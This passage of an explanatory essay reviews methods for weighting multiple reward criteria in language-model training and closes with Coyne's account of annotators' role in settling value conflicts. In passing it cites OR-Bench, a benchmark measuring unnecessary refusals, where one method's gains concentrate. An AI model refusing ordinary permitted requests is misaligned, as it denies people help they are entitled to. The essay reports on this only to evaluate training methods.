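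That correction isn't always right. The responses may really be similar on the second criterion, in which case it should seldom decide the winner. Or the judge may simply use a narrow range of scores for it.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, isolated the judge's part in this. They define a criterion's "gain" as the judge's average score for responses that satisfy it minus the average for responses that don't. Then

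effective weight = stated weight × gain

Each score was the log-odds of the judge answering "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether a response met a criterion. With a small model, Mistral-7B, as the judge, gains on one dataset averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion would have the same gain. Surprisingly, this made the rankings worse. The share of prompts with all responses in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

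Part of the reason is that rescaling also magnifies noise. Suppose one criterion has a gain of 20, another has a gain of 4, and random error is about 4 on both. Dividing each score by its gain leaves errors of about 0.2 and 1.0, so the criterion the judge assesses less reliably now adds five times as much noise as the other.

Their remedy limits extreme scores:

1. Pool the judge's scores for all responses to a prompt, on all criteria.
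2. Split them into a low cluster and a high cluster, and find the median of each.
3. Raise any score below the lower median to that median, and cut any score above the upper median down to it.
4. Average the results, using the stated weights.

If the medians are −8 and 10, a score of 25 counts as 10, and two responses can differ by at most 18 on any one criterion before weighting.

| Judge | Dataset | Raw scores, all in the right order | Limited scores, all in the right order |
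|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 42.1% |

Using the better judge helped much more than limiting the scores, but the limits made a clear difference in training. A model trained on limited scores averaged 52.2 on a writing test over three runs, compared with 45.8 for a model trained on raw scores and 43.3 for one with no training.

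In this study, the "right order" ranks responses by how many criteria they satisfy. By that standard, the polished but wrong answer scored with the 11-point rubric should beat the correct one, because it satisfies three items and the correct answer satisfies one. Limiting scores therefore helps equal weights work as intended, but this doesn't show that the weights should be equal. Fan and colleagues also found that one benchmark's official importance weights didn't reliably improve the rankings. This result is hard to interpret, because even ideal unequal weights could do badly when judged by a standard that counts every criterion equally.

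### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight may also suit one stage of training better than another. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, argue that once nearly every response satisfies a criterion, the remaining differences are mostly noise. At each step, their method sets

weight = (standard deviation / mean) for this criterion ÷ the sum of the same ratio over all criteria

Suppose correctness scores average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and format scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The ratios of standard deviation to mean are 0.056 and 0.5. If the weights are proportional to these ratios, correctness gets 10% of the weight and format gets 90%.

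Weighting each criterion by its spread relative to its mean can make unequal influence more unequal. If two criteria have the same mean and spreads of 0.4 and 0.1, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. Applied to raw scores, these weights make the first criterion move the total 16 times as much as the second, compared with 4 times under equal weights.

The gains were mostly small. Accuracy at using software tools rose by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. The score for summaries rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with one training algorithm and from 18.8 to 19.1 with a second. The method added less than 3% to training time, while another method that calculates weights from the model's gradients added 159% to 189%.

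He et al. tested only two criteria at a time, and neither was harm. If nearly all responses were harmless, harm would have little weight until harmful responses became more common. A developer can multiply the weights by fixed priorities to guard against this, but somebody has to choose those priorities.

*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 15 criteria one at a time, starting with the hardest, and keeps the earlier ones active. It adds a new criterion when scores on the current ones have steadied or a time limit expires. Each active criterion's weight is proportional to e^(1 − score), so lower-scoring criteria count for more. If two criteria are active, with scores of 0.3 and 0.9, their weights are about 65% and 35%.

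Across 16 tests, this method averaged 44.8 with a small model, compared with 39.3 for training on all the criteria at once. With a larger model, the averages were 62.9 and 57.6. But most of that advantage comes from two tests based on OR-Bench, a benchmark about unnecessary refusals. Without them, the method scores slightly lower than training on all the criteria at once with the small model (40.3 against 40.7) and higher with the larger one (60.6 against 59.4).

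The small model also did worse on two toxicity tests, scoring 52.1 instead of 71.2 on one and 63.9 instead of 72.4 on the other. Tong and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Weights chosen by the user

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, let users change the weights after training. Their method, MAH-DPO, gives one language model a separate output layer for each criterion. Each layer learns from preference pairs about its own criterion and produces its own scores for every possible next word. In use, the model combines them:

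next-word score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where each z is one layer's score and the weights add up to one.

With equal weights, MAH-DPO scored higher on helpfulness (0.639 to 0.618), honesty (0.369 to 0.348) and truthfulness (0.248 to 0.233) than a method that fixes the weights before training. In tutoring, MAH-DPO was more engaging (0.451 to 0.360) but slightly less accurate (0.689 to 0.705). A model with two output layers took 13% longer to respond and used 7% more memory than a model with one.

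The adjustable weights had little effect when Shen and colleagues trained models on examples whose helpfulness and honesty labels disagreed. Moving all the weight from helpfulness to honesty raised the honesty score by 0.010 and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.015. Keeping the labels separate in training mattered far more. A model trained on the same labels pooled together scored 0.340 for helpfulness and 0.073 for honesty, below the untrained model's 0.580 and 0.304.

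Users can get more control by having the model generate several versions of each step and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest. On mathematics problems, combining this with MAH-DPO gave 80% accuracy with an engagement score of 0.855, or 72% accuracy with 0.906, depending on the criterion the scoring model used. In a separate timing test, this selection took about four times as long as choosing among the versions at random.

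Letting users set the weights makes sense when they bear the consequences, as with a student who wants livelier explanations and accepts a few more mistakes. It makes less sense for harm to others, because a user could set that weight to zero and other people would suffer the consequences.

### Who should settle a conflict?

Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without its key. Full instructions would help someone who is locked out, but also a burglar. Annotators compare two responses, and 60% prefer full instructions while 40% prefer the suggestion to call a locksmith. What the developer should do with this result depends on why it asked the annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto describes three possibilities.

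If annotators are there to apply the developer's judgment to more cases than its staff can handle, they should choose as they think the developer would. If company policy is to suggest a locksmith, the 60% made a mistake and the company can overrule them. This approach makes it clear who is responsible, but gives the public no say.

Annotators may instead provide evidence, in which case whom to ask depends on the question. A few police officers would know more than a crowd of annotators about whether such instructions lead to burglaries. To learn what the public finds acceptable, the developer needs a representative sample and should record the 60–40 split rather than just the winning side. In both cases the developer still makes the decision, though it would be unreasonable to ignore good evidence. Even perfect evidence about burglaries wouldn't show how much convenience would justify one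 more burglary.

On the third view, annotators have authority, somewhat like a small legislature. If the developer has agreed to majority rule, the 60% settle the question even if the developer disagrees with them. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative panel and a developer that consents to follow its decisions. Coyne also accepts that the panel's discretion may have limits.

One of three objections Coyne considers to this view is that "authority" may seem too grand a word for people clicking on a screen. Coyne replies that the word means only that their choice gives the developer a reason to act, whether or not the choice is correct.

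Annotators also usually judge whether a response is harmful or helpful, which seems like giving evidence. Coyne answers that many of these questions are so open-ended, and the cases so hard, that annotators are making a decision instead. This argument is more convincing for an overall preference than for a narrow question, such as whether a response contains instructions for picking a lock.

The third objection is that annotators can't be independent of a developer that hires them and writes their instructions. Coyne points out that governments create agencies that operate independently of them. But such agencies often have legal protection, which an annotation panel would lack unless the developer provided it. The developer also keeps the authority if it can quietly discard results it dislikes.

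Mixing the three roles causes trouble. For example, a company that screens out annotators who disagree with its staff can't claim that the rest represent the public. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer appears to pass responsibility to experts or the public while keeping most control. Coyne also notes that vague instructions meant OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators could have judged outputs by company policy, community standards or their own standards.

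Coyne recommends separating the criteria and choosing the most suitable people to judge each one. Experts could judge facts, for example, while the developer decides on style. This doesn't settle who sets the weights between criteria. A representative panel has a better claim to set the weight for harm to others than the developer or the user, since its members could include people who would bear the harm.

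Asking the panel for numerical weights might not work well, because PRISM participants' stated priorities poorly predicted which measured features they rewarded in responses. The panel could instead judge pairs of responses on which the criteria conflict, and the developer could infer the permitted weights from the majority's choices, as Pan and colleagues inferred weights for individual MultiPref annotators. The deferral rule would return undecided cases to the panel. The panel would also need to check a sample of the automatic verdicts, since weights inferred this way sometimes predict the wrong winner.
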